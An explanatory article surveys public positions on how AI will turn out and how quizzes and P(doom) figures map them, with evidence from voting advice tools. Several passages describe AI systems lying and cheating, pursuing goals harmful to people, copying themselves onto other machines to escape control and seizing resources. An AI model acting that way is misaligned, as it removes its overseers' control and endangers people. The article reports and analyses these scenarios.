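# Mapping public positions on AI outcomes, from human extinction to incremental change

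## What positions do people hold on how AI will turn out?

Some people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to kill everyone. Others expect it to cure most diseases and make the world rich. A third group thinks it will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and a fourth regards much of the argument as advertising for the companies that sell AI. Quizzes, opinion polls, surveys of experts and charts of famous names are all meant to place people among these views, and they share a small vocabulary.

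### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for instance if machines ruled over people forever. People use "AI catastrophe" and "doom" more loosely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides experts' fears into two broad paths: people turning very powerful AI into a weapon, and people losing control of it. Someone who fears a terrorist with an AI-designed virus and someone who fears the AI itself can both say they fear doom, though they would probably want different precautions. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe, but people differ on what they count as doom.

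Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, though definitions vary. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quoted in *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, use the word for AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues report in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* that some experts use it for AI that exceeds the combined intelligence of humanity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold, meaning AI that can do most of the tasks people do.

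Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. When a system behaves in ways nobody intended, researchers call this misalignment, as Yoshua Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports an example from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. An AI told to cut carbon dioxide might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A more intelligent one would realize that whoever gave it the task wanted a better world for people to live in. This only partly reassures Hinton, who would feel safer if such a system's main concern were human well-being. At present, he says, its main concern is whatever goal someone gives it.

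A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A person can expect human-level AI soon but a slow takeoff, or expect it much later but a fast one. The case for a fast takeoff usually rests on a feedback loop that researchers call an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI and each improvement speeds up the next. In November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduced a podcast in which this was the main point of disagreement between two researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a chance of over 50% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Ege Erdil gave about 20%. Both thought the world needs a plan in either case.

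### Five positions

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that AI will cause human extinction unless people stop it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Soares is its president. The claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", a condition missing from the title and quoted by Lawfare. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that nothing holds AI at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and Go programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the example is better evidence that AI can pass the human level than of how quickly it would master politics or war. *The Problem* also argues that a superintelligence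 would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that a system that capable with wrong goals would be lethal. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports Soares saying in October that humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. Soares compares his confidence to that of a person playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, sure of losing but less sure which piece will give checkmate. He does not think the outcome is inevitable, though, and he wants nations to treat a rogue superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear weapons.

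Hinton, Bengio and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, think the risk is serious but still avoidable. Asked whether AI might exterminate mankind, Hinton told Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that there is "a significant chance of that", but that many things could still prevent it if people put in the effort. He wants independent evaluators to test models, and he likens good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, called for guardrails like those on nuclear arms in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). In late November a CBS News headline quoted him as saying "We're racing towards huge dangers". Amodei is the most hopeful of the three. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026)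 that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but that developers must make models more capable more gradually so that work on the risks can keep up.

Amodei, Bengio and Hinton agree about the danger but disagree about what a careful person should do about it. Amodei wants to build the technology carefully and make companies compete on safety. Bengio (2026) advises the opposite in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, where he writes that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years, believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. Hinton is glad that Anthropic warns people, but he is not convinced by the argument that it should press on in case China gets there first. A map that scores only the size of the risk would place the three close together and fail to show this disagreement.

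Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, expects fast progress in AI to bring great benefits, as he argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. On jobs, as Amadori and colleagues summarise him, he reasons that if AI did all existing work, the prices of existing goods would fall to near zero, people would spend on new things, and making those would create new kinds of work. *Can Humanity Survive AI* places him among the "AI boosters", who worry far more that regulators will stifle a world-saving technology than that the technology will do harm. Andreessen and Amodei both foresee enormous gains, but they disagree about whether to slow down. Andreessen believes a slower pace means people will die of conditions that AI would have cured. Amodei, who survived an early cancer and whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, shares that concern but still wants to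 slow down.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gradual change. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that even powerful inventions spread only as fast as firms, laws and habits adapt. A technology that is normal in this sense can still have large effects, as electricity did when it remade daily life. The AI researcher Yann LeCun reaches a similar forecast for a different reason. He doubts that making today's kind of system bigger will produce general intelligence at all, and thinks it will take scientific breakthroughs whose timing nobody can predict. One can also dismiss extinction without relying on a forecast of slow adoption. The psychologist Steven Pinker was sceptical of such scenarios in a 2018 book, and he returns to the subject at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), where he distinguishes AI safety, which is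 a practical matter, from AI doom.

The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the writer Ed Zitron think AI is overhyped and that the hype does harm. Bender and Gebru co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which argued that language models string words together without grasping their meaning, and that their builders were ignoring bias and environmental harm. Zitron objects mostly to the finances, because he thinks AI companies spend far more than their products can earn. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023) lists the kinds of harm these critics want people to look at, such as AI errors that lost people their state benefits and mistranslated testimony that led officials to refuse refugees asylum. It also objects that the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit worked from a different idea of safety.

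People who dismiss AI as hype make several claims, and some have held up better than others. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, which criticizes this position, describes a version it links to the psychologist Gary Marcus, in which bigger models bring diminishing returns, the limits are permanent, and Silicon Valley will probably never recoup its investment. The claim about diminishing returns now looks weak. By September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a year of "breathtaking leaps" in AI's autonomy, cyber capability and ability to speed up AI research. The claim about money is still open. Anthropic went public in November 2026 before it had ever turned a net profit, and Kennedy notes that it had committed $1 trillion to infrastructure. Ahmed's examples depend on neither claim, because a program that wrongly stops someone's benefits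 does damage whether AI in general is weak or strong. Someone could therefore stop believing that AI is weak and keep the rest of the position.

### How the words spread

The term p(doom) seems to have first appeared in May 2009, when a programmer named Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and, increasingly, in AI. He was writing about the end of the world in general, and wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). He suggested that frightening everyone might be good marketing. For more than a decade the term remained shorthand among the forum's readers and some AI researchers.

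After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the doomers went mainstream "practically overnight", according to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025). In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signers, among them Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By July, ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023) reported that experts were asking each other "What's your p(doom)?", half as a joke. The article's definition of p(doom) covered both AI that turns on humanity by itself and AI that somebody deploys against humanity. People well outside the field gave estimates too, including Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission.

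Many more people encountered the term P(doom) in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post on X that accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, and Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's alignment teams, publicly backed Coxon. Axios observed that people inside a laboratory may use a P(doom) of one in ten as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash.

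Some people call themselves accelerationists, but "doomer" is more often a label applied by others. Supporters of "effective accelerationism", usually written e/acc, want AI developed as fast as possible. They promise space travel and the end of disease if people who worry about AI stop obstructing it, and they mock those people as "decels". "Doomer" can suggest somebody who thinks catastrophe is certain. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) rejects "doomerism" partly in that sense, calling the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, but also uses the word more broadly for a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risks. Kennedy nevertheless calls Amodei "Doomer Dario", and says that people love to call Hinton a doomer too. Even Soares is not a doomer in the strict sense, because he denies that doom is inevitable. In practice, people use the word for almost anyone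 prominent who warns about extinction, including Amodei, who heads a company that builds AI.

### Three doctrines and two assumptions

Amadori and three colleagues propose a simpler scheme than the five positions, sorting experts' public statements into three doctrines. Two of the four work at ControlAI, a London group that campaigns against building superintelligence, and two at Conjecture, an AI company in the same city. The scheme describes what experts argue but not how many hold each doctrine, because the team did not count them.

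The dominance doctrine holds that whoever first builds superintelligence will be able to overpower everyone else. Once AI takes over AI research, even a small lead would keep growing, and rivals could not catch up. The leader would use its advantage to build weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or a missile shield that ends mutual nuclear deterrence. It could then easily disarm its opponents and keep the resulting order in place. The argument assumes that the builders can control what they have built. Amadori and colleagues add that the winner could lose power at home to a small group in charge of the system, or to one engineer with a secret way into it.

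According to the extinction doctrine, AI advances just as fast, but its builders lose control because nobody solves alignment in time. This might happen suddenly, if a system copies itself onto other machines, or gradually, as armies and companies hand over more and more decisions for fear of falling behind rivals that have already done so. Most goals require energy and computing equipment, so a system outside human control would eventually take resources that people need to live. Amadori and colleagues admit that the name is slightly too narrow, since the doctrine also includes futures where humanity survives in permanent subjection.

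The replacement doctrine is the broadest position. It holds that AI will take over some or most human tasks but the world will stay recognisable, with separate states and an economy in which people still take part, if only as consumers and owners of capital. Its adherents disagree about nearly everything else. Some expect workers to retrain and earn more, as they did after earlier waves of automation. Others expect almost nobody to have a job, and some of those worry that rulers who no longer need their people's labour will lose interest in their schooling and freedom.

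The doctrines differ on two assumptions: how fast AI will progress and whether people can control advanced AI. Believers in dominance or extinction mostly expect superintelligence soon, while believers in replacement mostly do not. Dominance and extinction differ from each other on control. Amadori and colleagues say that virtually all experts who think superintelligence is feasible in the near term agree that an unaligned one would escape control. If so, the answer to one fairly narrow question would move a person between these two doctrines: will anyone solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence?

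Pace is less useful for sorting positions. Amadori and colleagues put essays by Amodei and by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, under replacement, although both men predict dramatic progress within a few years. The essays qualify because they end with a world in which AI does most jobs but states and markets carry on. The scheme also fits the five positions unevenly. Yudkowsky and Soares belong under extinction, and Andreessen, Narayanan and Kapoor under replacement. Bender, Gebru and Zitron don't clearly fit any category, because their dispute is largely about which harms deserve attention now. None of the five positions matches dominance. Its clearest advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* urged the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China.

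Amadori and colleagues caution that the boundaries between these views are blurred and that many experts hedge between them. People who mainly hold the dominance view often also see a substantial chance of catastrophe. Some who expect extinction accept the dominance view's account of an arms race, which they think makes safety work more likely to suffer. Amodei appears under all three of the paper's headings, each of which fits him but leaves out most of what he has written. The paper cites him on democracies staying ahead of their rivals, lists his estimate of the risk of doom, and classifies his essay on AI's benefits under replacement.

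Most maps therefore place people on scales, either instead of sorting them into types or as the basis for those types. Three scales, or axes, are the most common. The first runs from near-certain catastrophe to near-certain safety and is usually measured by P(doom). The second runs from slow, modest change to a fast remaking of the whole world. The third runs from the belief that technology and competition determine the outcome to the belief that people can still choose it.

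## How do online quizzes turn answers into a place on a map?

Most online quizzes about AI follow the Political Compass, a website where people respond to 62 propositions and then see themselves as a dot on a square chart with one economic axis and one social axis. The maker of an AI quiz has to decide what the two axes are, which questions count towards each, and how far each answer moves the dot. Two quizzes can therefore put the same person in quite different places. Even within one quiz, swapping a few questions can move someone across the midline when their beliefs haven't changed.

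### Five quizzes compared

The AI Compass, made by someone who goes by bambamramfan, spread among programmers and bloggers in the summer of 2026. *The AI Compass* (Willison, 2026), a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, describes a version with 29 questions. It places users on a map with one axis running from bad to good and the other from overhyped to transformative. It also assigns each user one of 30 archetypes, each covering a region of the map. Willison got "The Garage Tinkerer", who runs AI models locally and enjoys building small tools with them. The maker later shortened the quiz. Imperfect's *graham-pilled toward ai* reports another blogger's result from version 11, which had only 15 questions and gave two scores as well as an archetype. The blogger scored +4.3 for impact, meaning how transformative AI is, and +4.9 for valence, meaning how good it is, which corresponded to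 "The Venture Capitalist".

Imperfect's *ai compass tests* describes two quizzes with other axes. The AI Future Compass, by Keaton, has 20 questions and places people by whether they think AI will be existentially dangerous or beneficial, and by whether they expect human institutions to handle it safely. The AI Safety Compass has 40 questions in five sections. Its alignment axis runs from scepticism about AI risks to prioritising AI safety research, and its access axis runs from closed to open-source AI.

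In October 2025, the newsletter Nonzero's *Are you an AI pessimist or optimist?* gave readers three pairs of short scenarios about persuasion, jobs and social life, with one darker and one brighter scenario in each pair. Readers picked the likelier scenario or marked both as "vanishingly unlikely" within ten years. They weren't scored or placed on axes, but Nonzero promised to publish the totals so that they could see how their answers compared with other readers'.

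An entrepreneur built the AI Futures Framework to examine the beliefs behind some investments. According to *Why I Built an AI Futures Framework Instead of Writing Another Prediction*, users set 14 sliders on topics such as AI capability, physical automation, trust and a possible "meaning crisis", and the tool matches their answers to one of 13 futures. *13 Possible AI Futures* ranks these from the most disruptive, "The Uncontrolled Advance", to the most stable, "The Plateau", in which AI stops improving and today's tools become as ordinary as spreadsheets.

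| Quiz | Items | What separates people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Compass (June 2026) | 29, later 15 | Bad to good; overhyped to transformative | A dot and one of 30 archetypes |
| AI Future Compass | 20 | Dangerous to beneficial; whether institutions will cope | A dot, with other users' results for comparison |
| *AI Safety Compass* | 40 | Sceptical of risk to prioritising safety research; closed to open access | A dot in one of four quadrants |
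| Nonzero test (October 2025) | 3 pairs of scenarios | The darker or the brighter scenario, or neither | Comparison with other readers |
| AI Futures Framework | 14 sliders | Beliefs about the next decade | One of 13 futures |

The choice of axes limits which disagreements a quiz can show. The AI Compass can separate a person who fears extinction from one who thinks AI is a harmful fad. Both would answer "bad", but they would differ on whether AI is overhyped. The *AI Safety Compass* has no scale for hype. Its alignment axis also combines two separate opinions, that the risks are real and that safety research deserves priority. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone might doubt that research will succeed in time and want a ban instead, so they may give answers that count against "Pro Alignment".

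Nonzero's scenarios have a similar limit. In its pair about jobs, unemployment rises rapidly in both versions. In one, the unemployed become so unruly that billionaires flee to bunkers in New Zealand, and in the other, AI's bounty leaves the unemployed "happy as clams". A reader who expects AI to change employment gradually can choose only "vanishingly unlikely". The same is true of a reader who expects mass unemployment in 12 years, because the question covers only the next ten. One reader complained that both outcomes in a pair might happen, and asked for an option to say so.

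### From an answer to an archetype

Scoring needs only simple arithmetic. The quiz first converts each answer to a number on an axis. On a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the numbers might run from −2 to +2, with positive numbers on the "good" side. Agreeing that AI will ruin education should move a user towards "bad", so the quiz maker reverses the sign for statements like that.

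The next step is to average the numbers for each axis. A maker who thinks some items matter more than others can give them larger weights. With *a* for the number an answer receives and *w* for its weight, the position on the axis is:

position = (*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary average. Doing the same for the second axis gives the other coordinate of the dot.

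The last step is to label the dot with an archetype. A simple method is to give each archetype coordinates and pick the one nearest the user by straight-line distance. Any method creates borders on the map, and one different answer could change the label of someone close to a border. Boing Boing's *The AI compass tells you what flavor Basilisk food you are* reports an AI Compass result on the border between "The Shrug" and "The Skeptic".

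Suppose a quiz places users on a good/bad axis by averaging their answers to three items. A user strongly agrees that AI will cost many people their livelihoods (−2), mildly agrees that it will improve medical care (+1), and mildly agrees that data centres will harm the environment (−1). The average is (−2 + 1 − 1) / 3 = −0.67, on the "bad" half of the map. The quiz maker then drops the item about data centres and adds two about benefits, one on schools and one on scientific research. The user mildly agrees with both (+1 each). The average is now (−2 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = +0.25, on the "good" half, although the user's views haven't changed.

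The label can change as well. For example, the quiz might have an archetype named "The Worrier" at −1 on this axis and one named "The Enthusiast" at +1, both at the user's own position on the other axis. In the first version of the quiz, the user is 0.33 from The Worrier and 1.67 from The Enthusiast. In the second version, the distances are 1.25 and 0.75, so the user's label changes from The Worrier to The Enthusiast.

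Changing the weights can have the same effect without changing the questions. If the maker of the original three-item quiz counted the medical item three times, the total would be −2 + 3 − 1 = 0, and the user would sit exactly on the midline. Any larger weight would put the user on the "good" side. No choice of weights is neutral, because even equal weights rest on the judgement that livelihoods, medicine and data centres matter equally.

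Equal weights work especially badly for fears of extinction. Suppose a user strongly agrees that AI will probably kill everyone (−2), but mildly agrees with five statements about how AI will help people before then (+1 each). The average is (−2 + 5) / 6 = +0.5, which places someone who expects human extinction among those who think AI is good. Because the scale stops at −2, an answer about extinction can cancel at most two mild agreements about benefits. A quiz maker could prevent this by giving the extinction question a much larger weight, but would then have to decide how many small benefits should offset extinction.

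Averaging also puts very different people at the centre. Someone who answers −2 and +2 has two strong opinions, while someone who answers 0 and 0 may have none, but both average zero. Even a single middle answer is ambiguous. Rosema and Louwerse (2016), in *Response Scales in Voting Advice Applications*, note that some people use the midpoint of a scale to express a neutral position and others to say they have no opinion. They advise designers to keep any "no opinion" button visibly apart from the scale, because people otherwise misjudge where the middle is.

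Users can check this arithmetic only if the maker publishes it. The AI Compass runs as a single web page, and Willison links to its source code, so anyone who reads code can look up how it scores each answer, though the code doesn't show whether the scoring is sensible. The introduction to the *AI Safety Compass* presents its two axes but gives no formula. The maker of the AI Futures Framework has written at length about its 14 questions and 13 futures but hasn't explained how slider positions lead to a particular future. Nonzero's test only counts choices, so it has no hidden arithmetic.

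### Evidence from voting advice tools

Makers of election websites faced the same difficulties long before quizzes about AI existed. A voting advice application is a website that compares a voter's answers to a few dozen policy statements with the positions of political parties and names the closest party. The Dutch StemWijzer began on paper in 1989 with 500 participants. By 2002, 2.6 million Dutch voters, a quarter of the electorate, were seeking this kind of advice. Because the results might influence so many votes, political scientists began to test the tools.

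*Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) cites a comparison of two online voting quizzes, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, at the 2006 Dutch election. Only 43% of people who used both received the same advice. StemWijzer recommended the Socialist Party to 28% of participants and Kieskompas to 12%. The quizzes differed in their statements, answer scales and scoring, so the comparison could not show which difference caused the disagreement. Later studies mostly changed one thing at a time.

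Walgrave and colleagues tested how the choice of statements affects which party a quiz recommends. Political scientists from four universities had drawn up 50 statements for a Flemish voting tool, balanced them across issues and between left and right, and tried them out on students. The parties stated their positions on all 50, and a random sample of 1,000 Flemish citizens then answered them too. The finished tool needed only 36 statements, which can be chosen from the 50 in about 937 billion ways. Walgrave and colleagues drew 500,000 of these selections at random and calculated each respondent's best-matching party under each one.

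Depending on which statements were selected, the Christian Democrats and their partner were the best match for between 5% and 32% of respondents, and the liberals for between 0.3% and 23%. These are the extremes of half a million trials, and most results were much closer together. The Christian Democrats averaged 16%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so roughly two thirds of the selections gave them between 12% and 20%. That is still a wide range, given that the voters, parties and scoring never changed and every statement came from a pool that experts had tried to balance.

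The pool itself also favoured the socialists and their partner. Averaged over all the selections, they were the best match for 39% of respondents, although they won only 16% of the vote in 2007. Part of the gap exists because people vote for reasons other than policy. But Walgrave and colleagues conclude that any batch of statements is likely to favour some parties, and that a different batch might favour others. An AI quiz would have the same problem if its pool of questions placed most people in the "good" half whichever questions the maker picked.

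Weighting the statements does not necessarily correct for a poor selection. When Walgrave and colleagues gave each statement more weight for parties that said more about the issue in their manifestos, the results became more sensitive to the choice of statements, and the average standard deviation rose from 4.3 to 5.5 points. Most of that increase came from the liberals, and the Greens' results became slightly more stable, so this is weak evidence against weighting in general.

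Louwerse and Rosema (2014), in *The design effects of voting advice applications*, kept the statements the same and changed the scoring. They recalculated StemWijzer users' matches from their actual answers under different spatial models, which are ways of turning answers into positions and distances. A majority of users would have received different advice under another model. Publishing an AI quiz's questions is therefore not enough, because the same answers can lead to different archetypes depending on the scoring.

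Even the number of answer options can change which party matches a user best. Rosema and Louwerse used data from a Dutch tool for the 2014 local elections, in which voters moved a slider that recorded answers on a 101-point scale. They rounded the answers of 7,318 users in three towns, and those of the parties, to shorter scales. With 11 points, 89% of users kept the same best match. With five points 73% did, and with two points about half did. They regard these as minimum effects, because people given fewer options may also choose differently, which rounding cannot capture.

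Across all the parties, users' scores on the five-point scale correlated at 0.95 with their scores on the 101-point scale, but the best match often changed because several parties had similar scores. Rosema and Louwerse therefore recommend that tools show a ranked list instead of a single winner. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the AI Compass, which places 30 archetypes in one square. Showing users the nearest three or four archetypes, with their distances, would show them more clearly how close those archetypes are.

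A map also depends on whether the items on each axis belong together. *Spatial Models in Voting Advice Applications* (Otjes and Louwerse, 2014) examined "electoral compasses" from ten countries, including Canada, Sweden, Egypt and Morocco. These compasses place voters and parties on a map much as the AI quizzes do. Each had a left-right axis and a progressive-conservative axis, and a party's position on an axis was the average of its answers to the statements assigned to it. The designers had used their own judgement to assign the statements, without checking whether parties' or voters' answers fit these groupings.

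Otjes and Louwerse made that check with Loevinger's *H*. If a set of statements forms a left-right scale, a party that supports a strongly right-wing proposal should usually support a mildly right-wing one too. *H* is 1 when the answers fit this order perfectly and 0 when they have no statistical association. By the usual rule of thumb, anything below 0.3 is very poor. On average, the left-right axes were strong and the progressive-conservative axes were very poor. The progressive-conservative axes did not exceed 0.5 in any of the ten countries.

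In the Netherlands, quiz designers put statements about the pension age, student loans and unemployment benefit on the left-right axis. But two left-wing parties, GreenLeft and Labour, supported reform of the welfare state, while the right-wing Freedom Party opposed it. Averaging these answers with the rest pulled the parties towards each other on the map for reasons that had little to do with left and right. Louwerse and Otjes (2012), in *Design challenges in cross-national VAAs*, found a similar weakness in the EU Profiler, a tool for the 2009 European elections, where most of the issue scales had low reliability.

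A quiz about AI could easily have the same fault. A good/bad axis might include items on artists' livelihoods, electricity use, medical research and extinction. If people who worry about artists are no more likely than others to worry about extinction, the average of these items will not measure any one attitude. The quiz maker cannot tell whether the items belong together by judgement alone and has to look at the answers.

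In 2015, Germann and colleagues proposed a remedy called dynamic scale validation. Designers launch the tool with axes based on their own judgement, test those axes on the first users' answers, and then remove or move the items that do not fit. The designers of EUVox, a tool for the 2014 European elections, did this, and almost every axis lost items. However, early and late users can give identical answers and be placed differently on the map. A quiz maker could avoid this by hiding the map until enough people had answered. The AI Future Compass has almost 600 responses, which may already be enough for a first test.

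Well-made tools still capture something real about people's broad positions. *A perfect match?* (2014) compared the advice of a Belgian tool with a standard left-right model of how people choose parties and found the two similar. Such tools are much less reliable at telling which of several neighbouring parties, or archetypes, a person belongs with.

### What users object to

The AI Compass drew similar complaints. One Hacker News user couldn't tell whether the maker had calibrated it by first giving the quiz to a large group of people, or by imagining how someone like the critic Ed Zitron would answer and drawing a region around the result. Another replied that even this was too charitable, because most of the questions and answers looked AI-generated. The data-visualisation site FlowingData also suspected this. If AI did write the items, testing them on real people would be more important,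 though the items would not necessarily be bad. The quiz had at least one informal success when Willison's own answers placed him in The Garage Tinkerer, the archetype for which the maker had chosen him as the public figure or "patron saint".

A Hacker News user found that most of the answer options ran along a single line from good to bad, with nothing for people who are resigned, indifferent or convinced that AI is inevitable, and no way to mark a question as not applicable. Someone forced to choose will pick whichever option seems least wrong, and the quiz will score that choice like any other, so a resigned person and a hopeful one may end up near each other on the map.

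The same user thought the biggest mistake was confusing prediction with ethics. Someone might believe that AI is the first step towards the end of humanity and consider that good. On a good/bad axis, this person could sit next to someone who expects AI to cure cancer, although their forecasts are opposites. Two people could also agree on every forecast, including large job losses, and sit far apart because only one of them looks forward to a world without jobs. A dot halfway along the axis could reflect a mild forecast or mixed feelings about a dramatic one.

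One question in the quiz combines the two kinds of belief by asking whether AIs are conscious and whether people have responsibilities towards them. A Hacker News user wanted to answer that an AI might be conscious without being owed anything, but found no such option. The user pointed out that people already make use of animals they believe to be conscious. Splitting the question would have solved the problem but lengthened a quiz that its maker has cut from 29 questions to 15.

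Some users objected to their labels. One blogger, whom the AI Compass classed as a "true believer", responded with a post titled *I wouldn't call myself a 'true believer'*. The blogger considers AI more useful and consequential than blockchain, but wants better regulation and worries about surveillance and the strain that data centres put on local communities. disassociated's *Use the AI compass to chart your AI archetype* (2026) records the same label and similar doubts. A person can score high on both axes by thinking AI powerful and on balance useful, without the uncritical faith that the label suggests, so neither post shows that the quiz miscalculated. FlowingData's author was placed near the centre as "The Org Chart Survivor", an employee whose company has made them its AI lead on top of their actual job, and thought that was about right.

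### The conversation-starter defence

Some quiz makers reply that accuracy was never the purpose. The maker of SimpleAI, a quiz with 24 personas, wrote on Product Hunt that people send their results to friends and argue about their accuracy, and that this is "exactly the conversation I wanted to start". The maker of the AI Futures Framework came to think the value lay in the questions, not the archetypes. Answering them separately forces a person to notice, for instance, that rewiring a house and driving a truck are very different problems for automation, though people lump both together when they talk about "job losses".

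This is partly right. The blogger who rejected the label "true believer" then wrote a more detailed position than any of the 30 archetypes offers, and might not have done so without the label. On Hacker News, the quiz led to a discussion of whether people would treat a conscious AI any better than they treat livestock. But much of the thread was about the quiz itself. People who share a result also usually share only the dot and the label, not the answers, so friends who want to find out where they disagree would do better to compare their answers one by one.

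The AI Futures Framework goes further by pointing out tensions between a user's answers. Its maker says, for example, that it is hard to reconcile expecting AI to become extremely powerful with expecting it to have no effect on society. A weaker version of that combination is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology. Someone who holds their view could consistently expect large advances in AI but modest effects over the ten years that the tool covers. The maker acknowledges that a tension doesn't prove an error and that there may be "a third thing we don't understand yet", which for this user would be slow adoption.

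The defence fails when somebody treats the results as data about what the public thinks. *Same but different*, which sorts the users of voting advice tools into types, cites earlier research showing that users of national tools are on average younger, better educated, more often male and more interested in politics than the electorate as a whole. They choose to take part after finding the site or getting it from a friend, and are curious enough to finish. Quizzes about AI probably attract an even narrower group, because the links circulate on programmers' forums and technology blogs. Nonzero was open about this and offered to compare its readers only with each other.

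More users do not fix the problem, and some responses are not sincere. Rosema and Louwerse discarded 182 of their 7,500 Dutch users for pushing the slider to one end or the other on more than nine statements in ten, which suggested they were only clicking through to see the result. People also retake quizzes to see what else they might get, and unless the maker removes the repeats, each attempt counts as another person. The Imperfect blog's author found the AI Future Compass's community results interesting and hoped many more people would add to the almost 600 responses. If the new users arrive through the same blogs, the total will grow without becoming more representative of the public.

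## What does a stated probability of doom measure?

A person's P(doom) depends on what counts as doom, the date by which it has to happen, the conditions the person assumes, and how the question is worded. Published figures often leave some of these out. Hubinger was clearer than most in September 2026, when he gave a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Axios lists estimates as high as 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, but gives no date or definition of doom for that figure.

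### One set of beliefs, several numbers

Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving by 2100. If it arrives, they think there is a 25% chance that people lose control of it, and if that happens, a 40% chance that everyone dies. For simplicity, assume that AI can cause extinction only in this way and that any loss of control or extinction would happen soon after superintelligence arrives. This person could truthfully report any of four figures as their probability of doom.

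| What the person means by P(doom) | Calculation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.60 × 0.25 × 0.40 | 6% |
| Extinction, if superintelligence arrives | 0.25 × 0.40 | 10% |
| Loss of control by 2100 | 0.60 × 0.25 | 15% |
| Loss of control, if superintelligence arrives | 0.25 | 25% |

An earlier date lowers the unconditional figures. If the same person gives superintelligence only a 20% chance of arriving by 2040, their probability of extinction by then is 2%. Assumptions about what governments do can matter just as much. The 25% might be an average of two cases the person finds equally likely, with a 10% risk if governments regulate AI strictly and a 40% risk if companies carry on unimpeded. If asked to assume that nobody interferes with the companies, this person would answer 40% instead of 25% without having changed any of their beliefs.

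Two people can also give the same figure and agree on very little. Someone else might put the chance of superintelligence by 2100 at 10%, the chance of losing control of it if it arrives at 75%, and the chance of extinction after that at 80%, which again gives 6%. The first person thinks superintelligence will probably come and that people will probably control it, while the second doubts that anyone will build it this century but thinks it would probably kill everyone if they did.

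Real estimates also depend on what they count. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who later led research at the US AI Safety Institute, put the chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at about 20%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in that time at 46%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, lists him at 46%. It lists Bengio at 20%, about the same as Christiano's estimate for most humans dying. Bengio reached his number partly by considering the chance that people would turn the technology against humanity, so it doesn't measure only the risk of AI acting by itself.

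Definitions also get lost when people copy figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a survey of AI researchers as giving a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years, although the question also covered outcomes in which humans survive without power. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares two figures as estimates of human extinction by 2100. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave 5% as of March 2026, with about 3 points due to AI, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave one in six, with about 10 points due to AI. But Ord's figure, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, is for existential catastrophe, which also includes a permanent collapse or an inescapable tyranny, so some of the gap between 3 and 10 may come from the definition. People who discuss the subject as a hobby don't share a single definition either. In an informal online poll of only 21 people, about 80% did not count it as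 doom if AI merely took power away from humans, although most surveys of experts do count it.

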